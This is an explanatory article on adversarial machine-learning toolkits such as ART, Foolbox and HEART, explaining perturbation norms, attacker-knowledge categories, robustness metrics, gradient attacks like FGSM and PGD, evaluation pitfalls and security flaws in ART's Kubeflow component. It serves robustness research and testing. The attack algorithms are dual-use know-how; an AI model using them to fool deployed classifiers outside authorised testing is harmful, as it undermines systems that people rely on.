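# Adversarial attack and defence toolkits: how they organise attacks, detectors and model hardening, and how the results are compared

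## Adversarial examples, attacker knowledge and the measures of success

An adversarial attack toolkit is a software library of algorithms for fooling machine-learning models, usually with defences against those attacks. CleverHans and Foolbox are two early examples. A researcher loads a trained model, picks an attack, runs it over a set of test inputs and counts how many the model now gets wrong. Most of these algorithms target image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Spammers had been adding "good words" to get e-mails past filters since at least 2004. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, date adversarial research on deep networks to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to an input could drastically change a network's prediction.

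The number of successful attacks in a run means little by itself, because it depends on how large a change to the input the researcher allowed and how much the attacker knew about the model. Papers often use the same word for quite different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

### The formal definition

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so x holds 3,072 numbers. Write f(x) for the label the model predicts, y for the true label and δ (the perturbation) for the list of changes the attacker adds. In the definition that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use, x + δ is an adversarial example if

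f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1.

The definition works only if the picture still shows what it showed before. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, explicitly assume that x + δ has the same true label as x. Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, in *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, add that the model must have classified the original correctly and that people must not be able to notice the change. No program can check what people notice, so researchers instead measure the size of δ under some norm and cap it at a perturbation budget ε.

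Four norms are in common use. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but everybody calls it one.) They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the larger, as two alterations of the same CIFAR-10 image show:

| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One value switched from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
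| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ is very common. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1. So ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 steps is about 3 per cent of the full range and is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. Some papers write the same budget as a decimal, such as 0.031 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

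Not everyone uses that budget, and the choice can greatly affect the results. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tests defences designed for ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Suya and colleagues report that almost all the transfer attacks they ran reached nearly 100 per cent success on undefended models at a budget of 16/255, but that success could drop below 60 per cent at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues point out that the norm matters too, because a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image (ℓ2, ℓ∞) may be much weaker against large changes to a few values (ℓ0, ℓ1).

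### What the attacker is trying to do

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the correct one, y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label, t, that the attacker chose beforehand. Untargeted attacks are much easier, so the success rate for one kind is a poor guide to the other. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, because an attack can aim at a particular class to guide its search but accept any misclassification it finds.

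There are also two ways to pose the search as an optimisation problem. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst input within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. A minimum-norm attack looks instead for the smallest change that works at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

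Dong and colleagues call the results "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations. Either problem is usually intractable to solve exactly, so attacks approximate the solution in practice. The distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation.

The two kinds of attack need different measures of success. An attacker with no limit on δ can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, therefore recommends reporting how much distortion an unbounded attack needed instead of its success rate, which should be 100 per cent.

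### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which show how each input value affects the loss. Dong and colleagues assume that this attacker also knows the details of any defence, as does NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case.

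A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. Dong and colleagues classify black-box attacks by what the attacker uses instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it and hopes that they also fool the target. A score-based attacker queries the target and reads the confidence scores it returns. A decision-based attacker gets only the predicted label. Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely labels, which is between the last two cases, yet Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that situation.

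"Gray-box" is meant to cover attacks between white-box and black-box, but papers define it differently. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, note that gray-box attacks "have more than one definition" and list three incompatible ones from earlier papers before choosing one.

For Rouhani and colleagues, the gray-box attacker knows the learning algorithm, the architecture and the defence mechanism, but not the parameters of the model or the defence. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. Its gray-box attacker instead knows the undefended model but does not know that a defence is in place. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and Li and colleagues use the term in the same way. Zhang and colleagues extend it to anyone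 who can query the model for labels or scores, and use "black-box" only for transfer attacks. They justify this by arguing that a query extracts information directly from the target, while a substitute model does not. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) also describes the gray-box attacker as having query access but not the parameters.

| | The gray-box attacker has | The gray-box attacker lacks | A label-only query attack is |
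|---|---|---|---|
| Rouhani and colleagues | algorithm, architecture, defence mechanism | parameters of model and defence | black-box |
| Liu and colleagues | the whole undefended model | any awareness of the defence | black-box |
| Zhang and colleagues | some of the internals, or answers to queries | the rest | gray-box |

Sources also differ on how to classify attackers with partial knowledge. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) doesn't use the term "gray-box" and treats partial knowledge as a restricted form of white-box. NIST counts a range of partial knowledge as gray-box, including access to data distributed like the training data, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) has a similar clause. Dong and colleagues assume that their transfer attacker has the training data but call the attack black-box, so the same attack can be black-box in a benchmark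 and gray-box under the NIST definition.

The categories do not run in order of difficulty. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' gray-box setting can compute exact gradients of the classifier but does not know about the defence, while Zhang and colleagues' label-only attacker has no gradients. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attacker who does not know about the defence "oblivious". They note that some papers had claimed "white-box" security after testing against such attackers, and that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is there. A defence that survives a "gray-box" test in this sense may never have been tested against an attacker who was trying to beat it.

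Most toolkits class label-only attacks as black-box, which makes success rates harder to compare. A toolkit's "black-box" success rate covers both transfer and query attacks, while one from a paper that follows Zhang and colleagues covers only transfer attacks. Rates can differ greatly even among query attacks. At a limit of 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report 20 per cent success for the best label-only attack and nearly 100 per cent for attacks that see every confidence score.

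Suya and colleagues also show that a comparison can favour the wrong attack when one attacker has more knowledge than the other. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the older Square Attack needed 2,317, but ODS-RGF had four substitute models and the Square Attack had none. The researchers gave the Square Attack the same four models, tried transfer first and ran the Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for ODS-RGF.

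Naming the type of access (transfer, score-based, decision-based) is safer than relying on a colour label such as "gray-box". Where "gray-box" is unavoidable, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) has a sensible rule that anyone who reports such an attack must state what the attacker knows and does not know.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Given the smallest successful perturbation d(x) that a minimum-norm attack found for each input, Scionis and colleagues compute it as

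ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of inputs).

For ten test images, an attack on model A might return these distances, in steps of 1/255 under ℓ∞: 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 14, 20. The 0 belongs to an image that model A misclassifies even without an attack. At ε = 4/255, six distances exceed the budget, so robust accuracy is 60 per cent. At ε = 8/255, four distances exceed it, so robust accuracy is 40 per cent.

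A second model, B, has the distances 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 11, 12, 12, 15, 16. Its robust accuracy is 50 per cent at both budgets. Model A is therefore more robust at 4/255 and model B at 8/255, but a table that reports only one of these budgets won't show that the order reverses. The robustness curve plots ρ(ε) against ε, and here the two models' curves cross. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from the usual reference value changed the rank of nearly every defence they compared.

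A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε from one run, because accuracy at each ε can be found by counting the images that need a perturbation larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, or a binary search over ε for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve to an ε large enough for accuracy to reach zero. If accuracy never reaches zero, the attack is at fault.

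Every such figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a widely used leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as correctness under all perturbations within the budget, and an attack tries only some of them. If the true minimum for model A's seventh image is 6 steps but the attack stopped at 9, then robust accuracy at 8/255 is 30 per cent, and the weak attack overstated it by ten points. Certified methods give a proven lower bound, which is often very loose. Audits of attack code use an optimality score based on the distance between an attack's curve and the best curve that anyone has found.

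Computation also matters, because an attack may improve if it runs longer. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Dong and colleagues plot a second curve, of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries, which distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 iterations from one that withstands 100.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate and robust accuracy usually do not add up to 100 per cent. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of flipped images by the number that the model classified correctly before the attack. For model A at 8/255, that is five out of nine, or 56 per cent, whereas 100 minus the robust accuracy is 60. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the two measures add up to 100 per cent only if the model makes no errors on clean inputs. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all the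 images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all the images, which would give five out of ten, or 50 per cent, for model A.

### Measures for detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject adversarial inputs. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also flags more clean ones. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

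Rouhani and colleagues tested their detector against a white-box attacker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It stopped 66 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 8.4 per cent. A stricter threshold stopped 84 per cent but flagged 27.6 per cent of clean inputs. Even the milder setting would be hard to use if attacks are rare. With 100 adversarial inputs among 100,000, it would raise about 66 correct alarms and 8,400 false ones.

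*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* combines attack and detector in one figure, the success rate under detection, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. If an attack changes the predicted class of half the images and the detector misses a fifth of the adversarial images, the figure is 10 per cent. It does not account for false alarms, so a detector that rejected every input would reduce it to zero.

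## How the toolkits arrange attacks, detectors and defences

An attack needs only a model's prediction, the range of valid input values and sometimes a gradient. PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine-learning frameworks provide these through different commands, so an attack written for one will not run on another. Many toolkits solve this with a wrapper, a layer of code around the model that gives every attack the same commands to call. The attacks sit above the wrapper, followed by the detectors, the defences that change the model or its inputs, and finally the code that measures the result.

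The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes attacks, detectors and defences. It began at IBM Research, and the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch now hosts it, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*. MindArmour, part of Huawei's MindSpore framework, is divided similarly into generating adversarial examples, detecting them, defending the model and evaluating it.

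### The wrapper and the attacks it admits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) calls a wrapped model an estimator. According to its *art.estimators* documentation, the most basic estimator must be able to train and predict, and must provide the shape of one input. The researcher also supplies "clip values", the smallest and largest values that an input may contain, which attacks use to keep their examples valid. An ε that doesn't match this range can ruin an experiment without causing an error message. For example, an ε of 0.03 allows almost no change if the images run from 0 to 255, while an ε of 8 allows any change if they run from 0 to 1.

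Query attacks need only a model's predictions. White-box attacks also need gradients, so the model's wrapper must include a function that returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. ART's wrappers for PyTorch and Keras have this function, but its general wrapper for scikit-learn, a library of mostly non-neural models, does not.

| What the wrapper provides | Example in ART | Attacks that can run |
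|---|---|---|
| predictions only | BlackBoxClassifier | query attacks, such as HopSkipJump |
| predictions, and gradients estimated from them | QueryEfficientBBGradientEstimation | query attacks, and gradient attacks at the cost of extra queries |
| predictions and exact gradients | PyTorchClassifier | query attacks and white-box attacks |
| predictions and the structure of decision trees | wrappers for tree models | query attacks and an attack written for trees |

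The model does not have to run on the researcher's own computer. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's BlackBoxClassifier needs only a function that takes an input and returns a prediction, and that function can query a remote model. *ART BlackBox Classifier*, a demonstration notebook from the toolbox, deploys a model on an IBM cloud service and attacks it over the network with HopSkipJump.

The second row of the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes the library's design. One of the library's wrappers replaces the true gradient with an estimate from a set number of predictions, so white-box attacks can run against a model that gives no gradients. Another averages predictions and gradients over random transformations of the input. Attackers need this when a defence randomises its inputs, or when the adversarial image has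 to survive being printed and photographed.

A wrapper can provide information that the attacker doesn't have. HopSkipJump, for example, never uses gradients, so it is still a black-box attack when it runs on a wrapper that could supply them. Version 1.0.0 has no separate class for gray-box attacks. To imitate an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, a researcher has to train a substitute with the same architecture, attack the substitute's wrapper and then give the resulting examples to the target's wrapper.

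### Attacks, defences and detectors in code

In ART, a researcher creates each attack by passing it a wrapped model, then calls its "generate" function, which takes a batch of inputs and returns altered inputs of the same shape. Switching to another attack therefore often means changing only one line. Version 1.0.0 listed 17 attacks on a model's inputs. The current index has 56 entries but fewer algorithms, because ART often lists the same algorithm once per framework. For example, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, has four entries. ART also has separate groups of attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model or recover information about the data it was trained on.

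The shared interface hides some choices that affect results. Nicolae and colleagues advise against giving an untargeted attack the true labels, because label information can leak into the perturbation. By default, the attack moves the image away from the model's current prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the attack may correct it. An experiment that counts every correct answer after the attack, including those for images the model originally got wrong, would then overstate robust accuracy.

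ART sorts its defences by where they act. A preprocessor alters the input before the model receives it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. A trainer changes how the model learns, usually by mixing adversarial examples into the training data. A transformer (unrelated to the neural-network architecture) makes a new model from an existing one, and a postprocessor alters the model's output.

Preprocessors and postprocessors attach to the wrapper. When an attack needs a gradient from a wrapper with a preprocessor, ART computes it back through the preprocessor, or approximates it if the preprocessor has no usable gradient. A researcher can therefore test the same defence with an attack that takes the preprocessor into account, by giving it the defended wrapper, or with one that does not, by giving it the original wrapper. Both results are called robust accuracy.

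Trainers need a model wrapper that provides gradients, so they cannot harden a model that returns only predictions. By default, the basic adversarial trainer in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) replaces half of each batch with adversarial versions. It uses failed attacks as well as successful ones, and according to ART's documentation, an attack with no limit on perturbation size can therefore add very noisy images to the batch.

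Detectors are separate objects in ART. Version 1.0.0 had one detector that learns from the inputs and another that learns from the activations (the intermediate values) of a chosen layer of the classifier. The researcher trains the detector and then runs it alongside the classifier. An attack on the classifier's wrapper does not account for the detector, so the simplest test of a detector in ART is an oblivious one. Version 1.0.0 also included a file for a combined detector and classifier, which an attack could target as a single model. The current index lists no such class, so a researcher who wants to attack both together probably has to write the code to combine them.

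MindSpore's *MindArmour Module Introduction* describes a smaller set of parts, with one base class each for attacks, detectors and defences. The defence class covers only adversarial training, whereas ART's defences include preprocessing and several other methods. The document lists no base class for evaluation and presents attacks as the way to evaluate a model. MindArmour also has a "fuzzer", which alters inputs with natural distortions and adversarial methods to activate as many neurons as possible and so expose unusual errors. Other tools test and protect the privacy of training data.

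Toolkits differ most in how they evaluate robustness. ART's early metrics mostly measured how large a perturbation the model could withstand or how sensitive its outputs were. AdvSecureNet, a PyTorch library that Melih Catal wrote for a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, reports attack success rate. It counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as Dong and colleagues do for untargeted attacks. Version 2.4 of Foolbox returned a distance for each image, with 0 for an image that the model already misclassified and infinity for a failed attack. A researcher can plot these distances as a robustness curve.

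### One complete run

HEART is a library built on ART. Its tutorial *How to Create Defenses*, written for people who test and evaluate models, goes through the whole sequence with ART's classes. It uses a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to sort overhead photographs into six classes such as "building" and "oil tanker". The tutorial uses only 12 images, so each image accounts for more than eight percentage points, and the figures are not a reliable measure of how good any defence is. The run is still useful because its code and results are public.

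The tutorial wraps the model and specifies a pixel range of 0 to 1. It then passes the wrapper to PGD, with ten steps and an ε of 0.03, and counts the correct answers before and after the attack. Next it trains a copy of the model on adversarial examples and tests that copy, first on the earlier examples and then on new ones computed against it. Finally, it tries JPEG compression.

| Model | Adversarial examples computed on | Clean images correct | Adversarial images correct |
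|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | the undefended model | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| after adversarial training | the model before training | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| after adversarial training | the model after training | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| with JPEG compression | the undefended model | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The improvement from four to seven disappears when the attack runs again on the trained model, because the old examples exploited weaknesses of the old model. Someone who stopped after the second row would have reported 58 per cent robust accuracy for a model that got only 33 per cent right under the same attack.

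The training settings are also odd. The tutorial trains with an ε of 0.3, ten times the ε of the test, but limits the attack to ten steps of 0.01. Starting from an unaltered image, those steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.1, a third of what ε allows.

The training also probably did not change the model's weights. The code creates the optimiser, which updates the weights, from the original model and only then makes the copy that it trains. A PyTorch optimiser updates the weights it was given at the start, which here belong to the original. If the code ran as printed, the three extra correct answers probably came from the running averages that a ResNet's normalisation layers update during training, not from adversarial training in any useful sense.

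The JPEG result has a similar problem. The tutorial calls the classifier "fresh" but copies the model that has just gone through adversarial training. That model already got seven of the old examples right without JPEG. On these 12 images, compression therefore seems to have added no protection against the attack, and it reduced the number of clean images classified correctly by two. The attack was also oblivious, because the tutorial gave it the undefended wrapper, although passing the defended one would have meant changing only one argument.

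For another preprocessor, total variance minimisation, the tutorial prints a clean accuracy of 58 per cent. This figure is left over from the JPEG test, because the code never updates the metric with the new model's predictions on clean images.

The tutorial also trains a detector on the 12 clean images and 12 PGD examples. On these training images, it flags every PGD example and no clean image. It flags three of 12 HopSkipJump examples, which were not in its training data. When a researcher attaches a detector to the wrapper, HEART leaves flagged examples out of the accuracy calculation and displays a robust accuracy of 1 if the detector flags every example. A detector that rejected everything would therefore get a perfect score, as it would on the success rate under detection.

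The code ran despite these problems. HEART includes a warning that attacks may still succeed against a hardened model, and a tutorial is meant to show the commands. But people copy tutorials, and anyone who copied this one would get plausible-looking numbers on any dataset.

### The other libraries

A library that supports only one framework needs much less of a wrapper. In TorchAttacks, the researcher passes an ordinary PyTorch model straight to the attack, as *adversarial attacks pytorch* on the website Best of Web shows. Foolbox supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, so it needs a wrapper. CleverHans covers attacks, defences and benchmarking, according to *adversarial robustness toolbox* on the same website. SecML-Torch has its own PyTorch versions of a few attacks, including PGD, and can also run attacks from Foolbox and from the PyTorch collection Adversarial Library (AdvLib). It can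 then keep the worst result for each image, which is a stricter test than averaging the results of several attacks.

| Library | Main scope | Frameworks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | attacks on inputs, training data, model secrecy and privacy | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | preprocessing, training, postprocessing, detectors |
| MindArmour | attacks, fuzzing, privacy | MindSpore | adversarial training, detectors |
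| HEART | ART's methods for test-and-evaluation teams | PyTorch in its tutorial | ART's, including detectors |
| AdvSecureNet | attacks on image models, evaluation | PyTorch | adversarial training with one or several models or attacks |
| CleverHans | attacks, benchmarking | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow | some |
| Foolbox | attacks, with a distance for each image | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | none |
| TorchAttacks | attacks | PyTorch | none |
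| AdvLib | attacks | PyTorch | none |

ART has the widest scope, so it suits someone who wants to compare several types of defence or test a model that is not a neural network. For running a handful of attacks on a PyTorch image classifier, an attack-only library is simpler and has fewer software layers where mistakes can occur. AdvSecureNet is attractive mainly because a researcher can write an entire experiment in a configuration file and share it. Its developers also claim in the documentation, based on their own comparison, that it is the first toolkit with built-in support for multiple GPUs across attacks, defences and evaluation.

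The same attack can test a model quite differently from one library to another, even if every implementation is correct. The introductory examples for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, set the perturbation budget ε to 0.007 in TorchAttacks, 0.1 in ART and 0.3 in AdvSecureNet. On images scaled from 0 to 1, the largest value is more than 40 times the smallest, and the TorchAttacks value is less than a quarter of the usual 8/255. Reporting only that FGSM was run with a named library therefore doesn't give readers enough information to interpret the result.

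Some toolkits now go beyond image classification. ART has wrappers for speech recognition and for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists new support for YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, from version 8 onwards. ART's index has no module for language models, but other toolkits cover them.

### Whether the code is correct and the attacks are strong

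A library's documentation can show that it has a class called PGD and which settings the class accepts, but not whether the class computes PGD correctly or whether the attack is strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness.

AdvSecureNet's guide for contributors illustrates this. Its example of a new attack adds random noise to the image, multiplied by a setting called epsilon. The class satisfies the interface, so the library could run it and report a success rate. But random noise is a very weak attack, and epsilon doesn't limit how much a value can change. The noise follows a normal distribution with epsilon as its standard deviation, so about a third of the values will change by more than epsilon. The class also doesn't keep the result between 0 and 1. The example is only a template and isn't presented as a serious attack, but an implementation of a well-known attack could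 have the same faults and still satisfy the interface.

An implementation can also differ from the published algorithm on purpose. Nicolae and colleagues state that ART's version of the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack, a minimum-norm method, used a different optimisation procedure from the original. ART's ℓ∞ version simplified the original and added a guarantee that the perturbation stays within ε. These choices may be sensible, but they mean that the Carlini and Wagner attacks in ART and in another library may return different distances for the same image.

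The only way to find out how well an attack or defence works is to run the code. Some audits do this by comparing one attack across several libraries, and DEEPSEC, a platform that tests many attacks against many defences, does it on a larger scale. ART's documentation describes adversarial training as promising but in need of very careful evaluation in each case, and refers users to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

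### Maintenance and security flaws

The newest release of ART in the records available up to June 2026 is 1.20.1. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page of download statistics, dates it to 7 July 2025. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases, on average about five weeks apart, so the eleven-month gap is a marked slowdown. But the project was not abandoned. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which checked the code repository on 9 June 2026, put the last update 180 days earlier, in December 2025.

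The releases before the gap changed what ART includes. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two new attacks and a new detector, and version 1.20.0 removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow. ART's online documentation still lists both frameworks, so a researcher could plan an experiment that depends on a wrapper ART no longer has. Many users also have older code. Version 1.20.1 accounted for 63 per cent of downloads in the most recent quarter that pepy.tech covers, and older versions made up the rest, though these figures include automated downloads by other software. Researchers who use ART therefore need to report the version number.

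There is less evidence about how well the other libraries are maintained. AdvSecureNet lists "active maintenance" among its advantages, but that is again the developer's own claim. SecML-Torch publishes a roadmap and marks its own versions of further attacks as work in progress. For Foolbox, CleverHans, TorchAttacks, AdvLib and MindArmour, the date of the latest release is a better guide than a list of features, which looks the same whether or not anyone still fixes the bugs.

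In May 2026, three security flaws in ART became public. All three are in its component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers, and they do not affect users who only call ART's attacks from a Python script. Two arise because the component uses Python's eval function, which runs text as code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker can put code into the settings that name the loss function and the optimiser, and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* describes the same problem in the settings for clip values and input shape, with a rating of 8.8.

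The third flaw matters most to anyone who tests other people's models. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* explains that the component loads model files in a way that lets a malicious file run code. An attacker who can put such a file in the storage the pipeline reads from, or point the pipeline to it, could take over the computer running the robustness tests.

The descriptions of all three flaws cover versions up to and including 1.20.1, the latest release. Red Hat advises its customers to let only trusted users create or change these pipelines. Its ticket for CVE-2026-31230, last modified on 5 July, was still marked as new and listed no fixed version (Red Hat, 2026).

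## White-box attacks that follow the gradient

A gradient-based white-box attack uses almost the same calculation as training, but it changes the input to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. The attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value. Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. These attacks differ in how far they move the input, how often they recompute the gradient and which loss they use.

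### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, which was too slow to run on every image during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

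where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by exactly ε and the attack uses the whole ℓ∞ budget.

The idea comes from linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. If each value changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, no changes cancel, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a linear model for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01. With ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by less than 0.02, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

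Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error rate of a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. That value of ε is about eight times the usual 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable.

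The formula in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) leaves out the sign function. Coding it as printed would produce a different attack, with changes that are proportional to the gradient and could be far smaller than ε, or larger.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

Take a classifier with three inputs, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.2. It gives the label "positive" when the score w·x + b is above zero. For the input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the score is

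2(0.5) − 1(0.5) + 0.5(0.4) − 0.2 = 0.5.

To change the label, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.5. Under ℓ∞, the best move shifts every value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.5/3.5 = 0.143. Under ℓ2, the best move is in the direction opposite to w. A move of length d lowers the score by d√(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.291d, so the smallest change is 0.5/2.291 = 0.218.

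| | Change to x | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest ℓ∞ change | (−0.143, +0.143, −0.143) | 0.143 | 0.247 | 0 |
| smallest ℓ2 change | (−0.190, +0.095, −0.048) | 0.190 | 0.218 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15) | 0.15 | 0.260 | −0.025 |

FGSM with ε = 0.15 produces the input (0.35, 0.65, 0.25) and flips the label. With ε = 0.14, it would leave the score at 0.01 and fail, and every other attack within that budget would fail too. One step is enough because the gradient of a linear score is w everywhere, so the best direction never changes, and FGSM moves as far in that direction as the budget allows. For a linear classifier with two classes, a failed FGSM attack therefore proves that the model is robust at that ε.

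### Several steps: projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose the score for the correct label depends on one pixel, and raising that pixel by d gives a score of

5 × |d − 0.04| − 0.05,

which a network with two hidden units can compute. The unaltered image scores 0.15, and the label flips only when d is between 0.03 and 0.05. At the start, the gradient correctly shows that the attacker should raise the pixel. With ε = 0.1, however, FGSM raises it by the full 0.1, jumps over the adversarial region and ends at a score of 0.25. The model is now more confident in the right answer than before.

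Something similar seems to happen on real images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

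x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which puts the image back inside the budget. Under ℓ∞, Π just clips any value that has moved by more than ε. In the one-pixel example, two steps of 0.02 reach d = 0.04, where the score is −0.05 and the label has flipped.

Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated sign steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget. They ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, although they accepted that isolated ones might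 exist.

PGD has been the default ever since, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. But the 100,000 restarts all used the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, so they are weak evidence of what an attack with a different loss would find.

### The smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, whereas DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the ℓ2 solution for a linear classifier, as in the table above. For a network with two classes and score s, they pretend that the network is linear around the current point and jump to where the score would then be zero:

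x(i+1) = x(i) − s(x(i)) · ∇s(x(i)) / ‖∇s(x(i))‖².

DeepFool uses the size of the score as well as the direction of the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, then jumps that far. In the one-pixel example, it would jump by 0.15/5 = 0.03, exactly to the boundary. With more than two classes, each iteration estimates the distance to every other class and jumps towards the nearest. DeepFool repeats this until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent so that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

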